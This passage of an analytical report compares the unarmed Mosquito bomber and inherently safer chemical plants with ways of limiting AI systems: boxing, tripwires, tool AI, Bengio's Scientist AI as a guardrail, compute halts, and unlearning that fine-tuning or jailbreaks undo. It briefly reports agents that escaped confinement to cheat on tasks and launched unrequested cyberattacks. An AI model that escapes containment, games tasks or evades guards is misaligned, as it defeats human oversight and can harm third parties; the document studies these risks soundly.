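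The Mosquitos also began to fly higher, so fighters had to climb further before they could attack. Crews moved from low-level raids to about 10,000 feet, and later versions of the aircraft flew much higher. They could still hit a target from that height because of Oboe, a radio navigation system. Two ground stations in England sent pulses to the aircraft, and equipment on board returned them. By timing the replies, the stations could work out the aircraft's distance from each of them, guide the pilot along a set path and signal when to release the bombs, so the crew did not need to see the ground. Oboe's radio waves travelled in nearly straight lines, so a higher aircraft stayed above the stations' horizon for longer and could use the system deeper into Germany.

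No. 139 Squadron became the first unit of the Light Night Striking Force, which eventually had eight Mosquito squadrons. Back to Normandy describes the force's work as mostly diversionary raids. A few Mosquitos would drop strips of metal foil, which looked like a large formation on German radar, and draw fighters away from the main force. On other nights they bombed several cities in small numbers, mainly to set off the sirens. The defenders had to decide which raids were real, and intercepting a few fast aircraft rarely justified the fuel.

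The Mosquito's record, including No. 8 Group's loss rate of 0.35 percent, is weak evidence for unarmed bombers in general, because Germany built its night defences to stop the Lancasters and other heavy bombers, which did most of the damage. Erhard Milch, who was in charge of German aircraft production, opposed the fast Heinkel 219 night fighter and preferred a new version of the Junkers 88, which was cheaper and good enough to catch a heavy bomber. Had the RAF switched entirely to Mosquitos, Milch would have had a strong reason to build the Heinkel in large numbers.

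The two groups also differed in too many other ways for a controlled comparison. No. 2 Group attacked small, defended targets and needed daylight to hit them. Its armed bombers went on short trips with strong fighter escorts, according to the history at NZETC, while its Mosquitos went as far as Berlin. That may explain much of why the armed bombers did better than the Mosquitos. No. 8 Group had newer versions of the Mosquito, and its figures include flights to report on the weather. It also flew most of its sorties after Germany had begun to run short of fuel and trained pilots.

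The closest thing to a fair test is No. 105 Squadron, which served in both groups. Back to Normandy describes its losses on day bombing as sometimes heavy, before it switched to Oboe raids at night. The squadron kept the same kind of aircraft, at least at first, but the move to night raids also changed its height, equipment and targets. The record shows that this combination of changes worked, but not how much of the improvement came from speed.

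### Dyson's argument against the Lancaster's turrets

If guns did little to protect bombers, the RAF might also have removed them from the bombers it already had. The physicist Freeman Dyson (2006), in *A Failure of Intelligence*, recalls arguing for this as a young analyst in Bomber Command's Operational Research Section. He and his superior, Reuben Smeed, wanted to take two gun turrets out of each heavy bomber and cut the crew from seven to five. They expected the bombers to fly 50 mph faster and spend much less time over Germany.

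Their evidence came from a study of whether experienced crews were safer. At the time only about a quarter of crews survived a tour of 30 operations, which implies a loss rate of about 4.5 percent per sortie. Bomber Command told crews that the danger would fall after the first few trips. Dyson compared experienced and inexperienced crews within each operation, so that both groups had faced the same defences. He found no difference in their losses, and concluded that most losses came from a kind of attack that no crew, however skilled, could escape or fight off.

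German night fighters carried guns that pointed upwards, and Dyson explains in a recorded interview that the pilot had only to fly directly beneath a bomber and fire. The bomber's gunners never saw the fighter. Smeed interviewed men who had been shot down and had made their way back to England, and most described a sudden burst of fire without warning. Even so, the section did not discover the guns until after the war.

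MONICA was a warning radar in the bomber's tail that squealed when another aircraft came close behind. It gave so many false alarms that crews usually switched it off to talk to one another. Dyson compared aircraft with and without it on the same operations, by type of bomber, and found that it made no measurable difference to losses either.

Dyson's reasoning about the gunners has a gap, because the men Smeed interviewed all came from bombers that fighters had shot down. If a gunner saw a fighter in time for the pilot to dodge it, the aircraft came home and its crew was not interviewed. Gunners were also lookouts, and the interviews could not show how many surprise attacks they had prevented. The study of experience is better evidence, but it only shows that practice did not make crews safer. A novice gunner may have been as useful a lookout as a veteran.

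The estimate of 50 mph also looks high. A Lancaster could reach about 280 mph. By the cube rule, reaching 330 mph on the same power would require cutting its drag by 39 percent. In 1935 the Royal Aircraft Establishment estimated that one turret added 14 percent to the drag of a much smaller bomber. If two of the Lancaster's turrets each added as much, removing them would raise its speed to a little over 300 mph. Losing the weight of the turrets, their ammunition and two men would add more speed, especially at high altitude, but probably not enough to reach 330 mph.

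Even a smaller gain in speed could have been worthwhile. In 429sqn.ca's *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command*, Dyson explains that losses varied widely from night to night, depending mainly on whether German controllers got their fighters into the bomber stream before it reached the target. A faster stream would have given them less time to do this. This is a weaker form of the Mosquito argument, since a Lancaster without turrets would still have been too slow to outrun German fighters.

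Bomber Command never tried the proposal, which went against the belief that gallant gunners were defending their crewmates. The head of Dyson's section never pressed it seriously with Harris. Dyson thought Harris might have listened and the change might have saved thousands of men. A trial with a few squadrons could have settled the matter within months. Without one, his estimate is still a plausible guess.

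### The Mosquito that kept its guns

The most common Mosquito was an armed version, the FB VI fighter-bomber, which had four cannon and four machine guns. Factories built about 2,300 of them, out of a total that Hendrix gives as 7,781. Pilots used the forward-facing guns in the nose against trains, ships, airfields and other aircraft, but the guns offered no protection against a fighter coming up from behind. Fixed guns caused much less drag than a turret and did not need a gunner.

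No. 2 Group flew this version after it left Bomber Command. A contributor to the forum discussion gives its daytime losses in 1944 as 29 aircraft in 1,732 sorties, or 1.7 percent. Flak caused 17 of the losses and fighters caused one; the rest are unexplained. The loss rate was a third of that in the unarmed period, but the drop should not be credited to the guns, because there were far fewer German fighters over western Europe by 1944, and flak had been the greater danger even in 1942.

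### Special units and boosted fighters

Göring told German aircraft manufacturers in March 1943 that the Mosquito made him "green and yellow with envy". That summer the Luftwaffe formed two special units, JG 25 and JG 50, to stop it by day and to fight the American heavy bombers. JG 50's commander, Hermann Graf, was the first pilot to claim 200 victories, and he could pick anyone he wanted for the unit. His mechanics polished the unit's Messerschmitt 109s to reduce drag and fitted tanks of nitrous oxide, which the pilot could inject into the engine at high altitude. The gas supplied extra oxygen where the air was thin, so the engine could burn more fuel and produce more power.

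The results were very poor. JG 50 shot down one Mosquito at most, and historians dispute even that one. Both units did better against American bombers, which were slower, flew in large formations and were much easier to find. JG 50 lasted only until the autumn.

*Mosquito versus the German fighters* includes a disagreement about whether German fighters could catch the Mosquito. One contributor points out that late versions of the Messerschmitt 109 and the Fw 190 were faster than the Mosquito, so they could catch it whenever ground controllers put them in the right place. Another replies that this hardly ever happened, and that loss rates matter more than top speeds. Both are right, because a slightly faster fighter had to start close behind the Mosquito, and the controllers could rarely arrange that.

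At night the boosted Messerschmitts eventually did better. In 1944 a unit called 10./JG 300 hunted Mosquitos over Berlin without radar, relying on searchlights to find them, and shot some down. Another unit, flying Fw 190s, waited in the Netherlands to catch Mosquitos on their way to Germany, but according to the forum it failed every time.

### The jet

The fighter the Air Ministry had feared, the Messerschmitt 262, arrived in the summer of 1944. It was the first jet fighter to see combat. Albert Wall and his navigator, Albert Lobban, were photographing southern Germany from a Mosquito at about 30,000 feet when Lobban saw one approaching from behind and noticed it had no propellers. Smithsonian magazine's *The Day Germany’s First Jet Fighter Soared Into History* dates the encounter to 26 July. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 177214*, a volunteer-written entry that lists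 the squadron's record book among its sources, dates it to 25 July and says the Mosquito returned to England on the 26th.

History of War's *Messerschmitt Me 262 Schwalbe* gives the jet's top speed as 540 mph, and the National Museum of the US Air Force's *De Havilland DH 98 Mosquito* gives 415 mph for the Mosquito. The two aircraft reached these speeds at different heights, so the comparison is approximate. A jet that is 125 mph faster closes a five-mile gap in 2.4 minutes, flying about 22 miles to do so. A turret that took 14 mph off the Mosquito's speed would shorten the chase by only about 15 seconds.

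Lobban first saw the jet about 400 metres behind, a distance it could close in roughly seven seconds. The Mosquito could not outrun it, so for fifteen minutes Wall flew at full power and turned hard each time the jet attacked. The jet made three passes without bringing him down, though the turns were violent enough to tear a hatch off the Mosquito. Wall finally escaped into cloud and landed safely in Italy.

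The jet failed partly because it was so fast. A pilot closing at 125 mph covers 100 metres in less than two seconds, and the 262's heavy cannon fired fairly slow shells that were effective only at short range. In *Mosquitos over Berlin* (2018), an interview about his book on the jet night fighters, the historian Andreas Zapf says that their pilots had one or two seconds to aim and fire. The jet had no air brakes, and its engines could go out if the pilot reduced power too quickly. So when the Mosquito's speed no longer protected it, it could still turn more tightly than its pursuer. The designers had not relied on this, and it worked only when the crew saw the attack coming.

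In December 1944 Göring approved night trials with three of the jets under Kurt Welter, a pilot with a record of hunting Mosquitos. Welter's unit had orders to protect Berlin, and its pilots could not attack Mosquitos raiding other cities, even nearby ones. Nearly all of them flew single-seat day fighters without radar and depended on searchlights. Only one pilot took the two-seat version with radar into combat. On his first mission with it, an engine failed and his radar operator was killed.

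Zapf found German records of 48 flights against the Mosquitos attacking Berlin in March 1945, the busiest month, 33 of them by jets. The Light Night Striking Force flew about 2,280 sorties to Germany that month. From September 1944 to the end of the war, he found 180 German flights, about 60 of them by jets, compared with more than 11,000 Mosquito sorties. Not all of those sorties went to Berlin, so the ratio there was less one-sided than these totals suggest, but most Mosquito crews can never have met a fighter that was looking for them.

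Nobody knows how many Mosquitos the jets shot down. Various lists credit Welter with about 25 at night, but only three of the jets' claims seem to match British records. Zapf found no reports of individual victories by Welter and declined to print a score. He doubts Welter simply lied. In the dark, a pilot who saw his shells hit and the Mosquito twist away might believe he had destroyed it. One of Welter's pilots claimed a Mosquito that got home with its tail almost shot off.

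The fighter that the sceptics of 1938 predicted did therefore arrive, but too late to change the result. Smithsonian magazine estimates that Germany built about 1,400 Me 262s and that only 300 of them saw combat. The Luftwaffe was short of fuel, skilled pilots and safe airfields. From the summer of 1944 the Mosquito could no longer outrun the best German fighter, and its crews were safe largely because there were so few of those fighters.

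### British replies in power and height

British engineers had been trying to preserve the lead since 1942. That June they fitted the Mosquito prototype with Merlin engines that compressed air in two stages, which helped them keep their power at heights where other engines lost it. According to History of War's *De Havilland Mosquito B Mk IX*, the prototype reached 40,000 feet that month and later flew at 432 mph, 50 mph faster than the bomber then in service. The B IX, which had similar engines, reached the squadrons in 1943. Its successor, the B XVI, had a pressurised cabin and could operate at 35,000 feet, according to History of War's *De Havilland Mosquito B Mk XVI*.

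None of this was enough against a jet that was more than 100 mph faster and could climb to about 37,500 feet, so the engineers pursued height instead of speed. They gave the PR 32, a photographic version, longer and lighter wings and removed as much weight as they could. Rickard (2007), in *De Havilland Mosquito PR Mk 32*, gives its ceiling as 42,000 feet, roughly 4,500 feet above the jet's. De Havilland converted only five, and the first went into action on 4 December 1944. The extra height was effective for a camera aircraft, but a fully loaded bomber could not have reached it.

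### Unarmed jets and the missile

After the war the RAF stopped putting defensive guns on its new bombers. A jet, the English Electric Canberra, replaced the last front-line Mosquito bomber in 1953. The standard Canberra bomber had no guns, and neither did the Valiant, Vulcan and Victor, the "V-bombers" that carried Britain's nuclear weapons. Their crews relied on speed, height and equipment for jamming enemy radar.

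The American U-2 spy plane, which began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, relied most heavily on height. It was unarmed and not especially fast, but it cruised at about 70,000 feet. Soviet radar tracked it from the first flight, but fighters repeatedly failed to climb high enough to reach it. The Central Intelligence Agency, which ran the flights, had expected Soviet defences to catch up in about two years, but they took almost four.

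On 1 May 1960 a Soviet S-75 missile exploded close behind a U-2 near Sverdlovsk and brought it down. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, parachuted out and was captured. A missile is free of most of the limits that had made the stern chase so hard for fighters. It does not need fuel for the journey home or a pilot who has to aim in two seconds, and it can climb to 70,000 feet in about a minute. No bomber of the time could fly high or fast enough to be safe from it. In 1963 the RAF began moving its V-bombers to low-level attack, where the missiles' radar would have trouble detecting them.

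## Safety by leaving things out: from chemical plants to non-agentic AI, 1978 to 2026

The Mosquito and the U-2 flew without guns and were safe as long as the enemy could not reach them. In the 1970s, chemical engineers began designing plants without the dangerous material itself. Their approach is closer to a capability limit on an AI system, because a chemical that is not in the plant cannot escape, even if equipment fails or operators make mistakes. After almost fifty years of experience with this approach, engineers still use alarms as well.

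### Kletz's rule

In June 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant held a large amount of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, above its normal boiling point, so when a pipe failed the liquid turned into a cloud of vapour and ignited. According to IChemE, the British institution for chemical engineers, a cooler process or a more distant control room would have made the consequences much less severe.

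In a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI asked whether plants needed such large stocks of flammable and toxic materials, whether safer materials would do, and whether the process had to run so hot or at such high pressure. Designers had usually accepted whatever quantity the process required and added equipment to contain it. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2012), an article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), dates the lecture to 1977 and its publication to May 1978. Another AIChE article dates the lecture to 1978 and names Flixborough as its inspiration.

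Engineers now call this inherently safer design and divide it into four strategies: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, is the standard example used to argue for minimising. Methyl isocyanate, a very toxic chemical, leaked from a storage tank at a pesticide plant and killed thousands of people. The chemical was an intermediate, which the plant made and then used up. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* points out that storing it was convenient but unnecessary. If the plant had used the chemical as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. Within a year, many companies had reduced or eliminated similar stocks.

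Substituting means, for example, switching from a solvent-based paint to a water-based one. Moderating means keeping a hazardous material in a milder form. NSPE, the American society for professional engineers, gives the example of ammonia, which quickly forms a toxic cloud if it escapes. A 19 percent solution in water does not boil at ordinary temperatures, so a spill produces no large cloud. Simplifying means removing needless complexity, so that operators make fewer mistakes and the plant tolerates the ones they make.

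### Why plants keep their alarms

Hendershot ranks safety measures by what they depend on. Inherent measures remove or greatly reduce the hazard. Passive measures, such as a wall around a tank, work without anything switching on. Active measures, such as sprinklers and automatic shutdowns, have to operate when something goes wrong. Procedural measures depend on people following rules and training. He considers the inherent and passive kinds the most reliable.

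A plant cannot release a chemical it does not contain, even if its alarms and operators fail. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs at a plant once every ten years, and the alarm and the operator together miss one fault in a hundred. That plant would have a release about once every thousand years, but a thousand such plants would have about one a year. Real alarms also deteriorate, and at Bhopal several protective systems were out of service on the night of the leak.

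Inherently safer plants are often cheaper because a smaller stock of hazardous chemicals needs smaller equipment. Similarly, the Mosquito was simpler to build without turrets.

But engineers cannot remove every hazard. Petrol is useful because it burns, so no refinery can make it without a risk of fire. Every process also has several hazards, and reducing one may increase another. A smaller tank, for instance, needs more deliveries, so the chemical travels by road more often. For these reasons Hendershot thinks a plant needs all four kinds of measure. Kletz agreed. He wanted designers of new plants to make a small stock one of their aims, but he did not want to ban large stocks. He was sure that good design and operation could keep them under control where they were essential.

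Under Kletz's rule, the designer first asks whether a hazard is necessary, and then guards whatever is left. How far this works for AI depends largely on whether a dangerous capability is more like the chemical intermediate at Bhopal, which nobody needed to store, or the flammability of petrol, which makes it useful as a fuel. A customer-service chatbot has no use for detailed virology, so a developer can try to keep that knowledge out. The ability to plan is much harder to leave out, because it is a large part of what customers are paying for.

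### Bostrom's stunting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known early list of ways to limit a very capable AI, which he called capability control methods, in *Superintelligence* (2014). "Boxing" confines the system so that it can affect the world only through a restricted channel. Incentive methods arrange for cooperation to serve the system's goals, for example by giving it reward tokens that its makers control. "Tripwires" are tests, possibly hidden from the system, that shut it down if they detect dangerous activity. Tripwires count as oversight in this report, so Bostrom's category is wider than capability limits.

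"Stunting," the method closest to leaving something out, means limiting a system's intellectual abilities or its access to information. A developer might run the system on slow hardware, give it little memory, or let it see data about only one subject.

Bostrom doubted that stunting an AI would solve the problem. A system stunted too much is just ordinary software, while one stunted too little may be clever enough to make itself more intelligent. Even if one developer got the balance right, another could build a system without the limits.

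He also doubted that a narrow set of data would keep a superintelligent system ignorant of everything else. A peptide chemistry database contains clues about the people who compiled it, such as what they could measure and what interested them. A sufficiently intelligent system might infer a lot from these clues, and more from its own program code.

The dilemma is serious only if no useful system lies between the two extremes. For narrow tasks, such systems clearly exist. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, is very useful to biologists and has no apparent way to make itself more intelligent. The difficulty is with systems meant to be general. A developer would have to find the point at which such a system becomes dangerous without going past it, and better training methods or more computing power could later move the system past that point.

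### Oracles, tools and services

Another approach restricts what an AI system does without limiting its intelligence. An oracle AI, for example, only answers questions. In their 2012 paper *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found that this restriction did not remove the danger, since people act on the answers.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes two ways an oracle can go wrong. An oracle that aimed to be as accurate as possible over the long term would have a reason to make the world more predictable. Even without that aim, an oracle could face a question with more than one correct answer, because its answer affects the outcome. If it publicly predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas if it predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there and the bank survives. Either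 prediction would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related proposal in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about superintelligent agents. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between agents and tools. An agent works out which action would best achieve a goal and carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to the user. Google Maps, for example, finds and displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky saw no reason a far more capable system could not work the same way. His safety argument combines a limit on the tool, which cannot carry out its plan, with oversight by a person, who reads the plan before anyone acts on it.

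The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would not stay tools, and he gave two reasons. First, a person who has to approve every step slows the system down, and in a business such as share trading the slower system loses. Second, he argued that acting helps a system become more intelligent. Deciding which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to work on a problem is itself a choice of action, so a system that learns to choose well will overtake one that cannot choose. If he is right, a company that sells only tools would end up with products that are less useful and less intelligent than its competitors' agents.

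Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that society could get superhuman abilities from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, without building one general agent. One service might design a circuit, another might test it, and others would develop new services. Since then, developers have mostly built more general systems, and a single language model now translates, writes programs and plans. People can still limit such a model's tasks, time and resources, as Drexler proposed, but somebody has to set and enforce those limits, whereas a program that can only design circuits needs no rule to keep it to that task.

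### How Scientist AI would work

The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, from a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. The team argues that a system needs all three to cause the loss of control they fear. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals, and limits the affordances to reporting probabilities. Removing one of the three should be enough, but they restrict two in case one restriction fails.

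The system would have two parts. A world model would propose theories that explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The world model would weight each theory by a standard rule from Bayesian statistics:

weight of a theory ∝ prior × likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the theory is correct. The prior favours short theories by halving a theory's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. A theory that needs 10 more bits than its rival therefore starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. The team hopes that this will also count against theories with hidden goals, since describing a goal takes extra bits.

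The inference machine then averages over the theories:

P(answer | question) = sum over all theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, and one predicts no chance that a new drug will cause liver damage while the other predicts a 90 percent chance. Averaging their predictions gives 45 percent. Ordinary training might settle on either theory. If it settled on the first, the system would confidently report that the drug was safe.

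Nobody can list every theory, so the team would train a neural network to approximate the calculation. They propose GFlowNets, a method that trains a network to produce each candidate with a probability proportional to its score. A GFlowNet should return all the good theories, while a network trained only to find the highest score might keep returning the same one. The world model could also generate artificial examples for training the inference machine, much as the rules of Go let a program play unlimited practice games. More computing power should bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities. But researchers had tried these methods only on small theories in particular fields, and the team acknowledges in the 2025 paper that nobody had shown how to scale them up.

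The system would also treat human writing differently from the way a chatbot does. A language model first learns to continue text, so it learns to imitate the people who wrote the text, including their lies and their wish to survive. Scientist AI would record "this person wrote X" as a fact, treat the truth of X as a separate unknown, and try to explain why the person wrote it. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares this to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

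Finally, the system would have no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next. For research, it could estimate which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories, and people would then run it.

### Training a predictor to have no stake in the outcome

In July 2026 Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a formal argument that such a predictor would be safe (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards a predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers train chatbots partly on whether people approve of their replies, which can teach them to flatter. A predictor trained only to explain a fixed set of data has no such incentive. It can still predict the effects of its own answers, but training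 never favours one version of the predictor over another because of those effects.

The main result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R measures how common dangerous predictors are before training. The team sorts randomly initialised predictors into groups with similar error, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

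The proof is short and follows almost directly from the definitions. Its value depends on whether R and C are small, and nobody has measured either. The case for a small R is that these harms require many coordinated errors. For example, a plot might succeed only if the predictor underestimates the danger in 20 separate safety checks. If each error had a 10 percent chance and the errors were independent, all 20 would occur once in 10^20 attempts. But errors in trained networks are often related, because one misconception can affect all 20 answers. C has to account for this, and the case for a small C is that nothing in training pushes towards the dangerous errors. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about how networks learn that experiments would have to test.

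The result also covers less than the word "safe" suggests. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, attacks through cleverly worded questions, and agents that people build on top of the predictor. The whole approach depends on a step that separates claims from facts. They specify what this step must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

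Agents built on top of the predictor are the most awkward exclusion, because they would be easy to build. A user could ask what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, describe the result in the next question, and repeat. A short program could automate this loop. The whole system would then pursue the user's goal with all of the predictor's intelligence, even though the predictor itself would still have no goals.

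A capability limit, as defined here, must hold no matter who uses the system. Scientist AI would not meet that test for misuse, because a predictor accurate enough about biology to help cure diseases could also help someone design a weapon. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and proposes guardrails, security measures and laws to deal with it. Scientist AI is better understood as a limit on the system's own goals, which addresses the danger that an AI system will turn against people.

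### A limited system as a guard

Bengio's team expects other companies to build agents anyway, so it also wants Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail. Scientist AI would block an agent's action if harm seemed too likely under any plausible reading of the safety rules.

The 2026 paper gives a more precise rule for the predictor's own answers. The guard withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set factor. Checking each answer separately may not be enough. With a limit of 10 percent, for example, the guard would allow 100 answers that each raised the odds by 5 percent, though together they would raise the odds about 130-fold (1.05^100). The guard may take earlier answers into account, but the paper still has to assume separately that the total stays acceptable.

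The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe. That is reasonable for a question-answering system, but a guard that suddenly blocks an agent controlling a power grid may cause harm. Bengio and colleagues note that such cases need a cautious default action.

In this role Scientist AI is part of oversight, and *AI Safety* (2026) calls the predictor a "supervisory model" that complements independent verification and controls on the wider system. Its limits would make the monitoring more trustworthy, because a predictor with no goals has no reason to collude with the agent it monitors. The unarmed Mosquito played a somewhat similar role supporting the armed Lancasters.

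### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). The Canadian publication Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million, probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership, according to Soltys's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

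By late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed papers but no released Scientist AI. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models. So no one can yet test whether a goal-free predictor is as useful as its designers expect.

The guardrail will be difficult to build well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires it to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the AI may find ways around it. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the leading companies, which spend far more than C$300 million on computing. Its short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model. That is much cheaper, but the guardrail would start from a model trained to imitate people, the source of risk that Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

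LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that accuracy and safety don't trade off, because the same honesty provides both. That may be true within the predictor, but customers still face a trade-off between a system that predicts and one that gets the work done. LawZero is already researching ways to build agents on top of its predictor.

### Caps on autonomy and general capability

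If some developers will always build the more dangerous system, governments could ban it, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues they should in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Like Casper and Mindermann, he is most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of these, such as a very intelligent but narrow scientific program, but would bar companies from building smarter-than-human systems with all three.

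A rule against combining the three properties is hard to enforce directly, because each is a matter of degree and a customer can add autonomy with a short program. Aguirre therefore relies mainly on limiting computing power, which regulators can measure. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes his plan as using controls built into chips to enforce limits on training. The plan would also make developers more liable for harm from systems with all three properties.

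Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised. They examined Aguirre's plan and four others, and listed 35 technical measures that a halt or restriction might use. These include tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, watching for new chip factories, protecting whistleblowers, and recording where key researchers work. They rated 15 as ready to use, but eight, including chips that can report their own location, lacked even a working prototype.

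A halt on these lines would shift monitoring from what AI systems do to who owns chips and how they use them, without reducing the total amount by much. That may still be worthwhile. A data centre is large and uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors may find it easier to watch than a very capable agent, which might hide what it is doing.

The plan that needs the least monitoring is a moratorium on making new AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced factories would have to stop, and rival governments could check that they had. But the chips already in use would keep running, and researchers would keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power. If the computing power needed halved every year, after five years a developer could reach the forbidden capability with 1/32 of the original amount. The moratorium's safety margin would shrink, much as the Mosquito's speed advantage did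 when fighters improved. Barnett and colleagues therefore also consider banning some research on training methods, a ban that would require closer surveillance of researchers.

### The case against restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions on AI. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they favour resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that limiting powerful models to a few approved companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Fewer people would have the tools and experience to build defences, so society would be unprepared if the restriction failed.

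Their argument is strong where the same ability serves both attackers and defenders. A model that cannot find flaws in software cannot help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, but it also cannot help the hospital fix those flaws. If the criminal can get an unrestricted model elsewhere, the restriction gives the criminal an advantage over the hospital.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much weaker against a developer who leaves something out of its own product. A chemical company that stops storing a toxic intermediate does not weaken the local fire service, and a hospital could buy an AI tool that only reads scans without making anyone else less resilient. The objection therefore applies mainly to caps and halts, and much less to Scientist AI or narrow tools.

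It also depends on how much time there is to build defences. They cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Safety rules and the habits of organisations slow adoption further, especially where mistakes are costly. Slow adoption would give people more time to prepare. But an agent can cause damage outside the organisation that uses it, so a hospital that is slow to adopt AI may still be harmed by someone else's agent.

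### Did the market choose agents?

Gwern's prediction has held up well so far. By early 2025 the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents, as Bengio's team complained at the time. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that had escaped confinement to cheat on their tasks and had launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Many people still use AI only to answer questions, but the same models now power both chatbots and agents, so whether a model remains a tool depends mostly on the software around it.

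The technical half of his argument also looks sound. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving results and has made models better at both reasoning and acting. This is a problem for Scientist AI, whose training forbids rewards based on the effects its answers have in the world. Its designers expect to make up the difference with better explanations and more computing power, but they have not yet shown that they can.

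Narayanan and Kapoor had expected agents to be held back by a "capability-reliability gap", the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably. The incidents of 2026 suggest that developers were willing to run powerful agents before closing that gap. The incidents do not refute the prediction of slow adoption in high-risk work, because an incident count does not measure how much work hospitals or banks had handed over to agents.

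Restriction is possible under market pressure. Chemical companies had Kletz's advice for about six years before Bhopal, and many cut their stocks of hazardous chemicals only after the disaster. They could do so quickly because they could make the same products without the stockpiles. An AI company that gives up autonomy in its systems has to sell a different product, so it would probably need a law that also binds its competitors, or customers who prefer a system that cannot act.

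## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of models, 2023 to 2026

Scientist AI would have no goals. Developers can also leave particular facts out of an ordinary language model. Since 2023, researchers have built models meant to lack knowledge of a subject, tried to teach them the subject again, and measured how long the ignorance lasted.

### Refusing and not knowing

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, so it does not limit the model's capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepts that classifiers also leave the underlying model's knowledge unchanged, so a determined attacker may still reach it. A cleverly worded request, known as a jailbreak, or a little fine-tuning can get a model to reveal knowledge it was trained to withhold, but not knowledge it lacks.

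### Unlearning and relearning

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so in 2023 and 2024 many researchers tried to remove knowledge from existing models. They needed a way to measure success without publishing a list of dangerous facts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a widely used test, whose initials stand for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and computer security that is harmless in itself but close to the dangerous material. One question asks which modified viruses can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would also need to know.

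The WMDP team also developed an unlearning method, RMU. It feeds the model text on the unwanted subject and adjusts the weights until the model's internal signals for that text look random, while keeping its signals for other text the same. Ideally, the model then fails questions on that subject and works as before on everything else.

The team designed this method for models that stay on a company's servers, where users cannot access the weights. To test what would happen if the weights were public, the researchers applied an early version, called CUT, to Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights. They then fine-tuned the model on computer-security text that the method was supposed to leave alone, and the model regained the performance it had lost.

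Other researchers had the same experience. According to a review, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), unlearned models can quickly relearn hazardous knowledge, even from a small amount of harmless text on an unrelated subject. Unrelated text cannot teach a model virology, so the virology must still have been in the weights, and unlearning had only made it harder to reach, much as refusal does.

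### Deep Ignorance

Since removing knowledge from a model is so hard, a developer can try to keep it out from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of this approach. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

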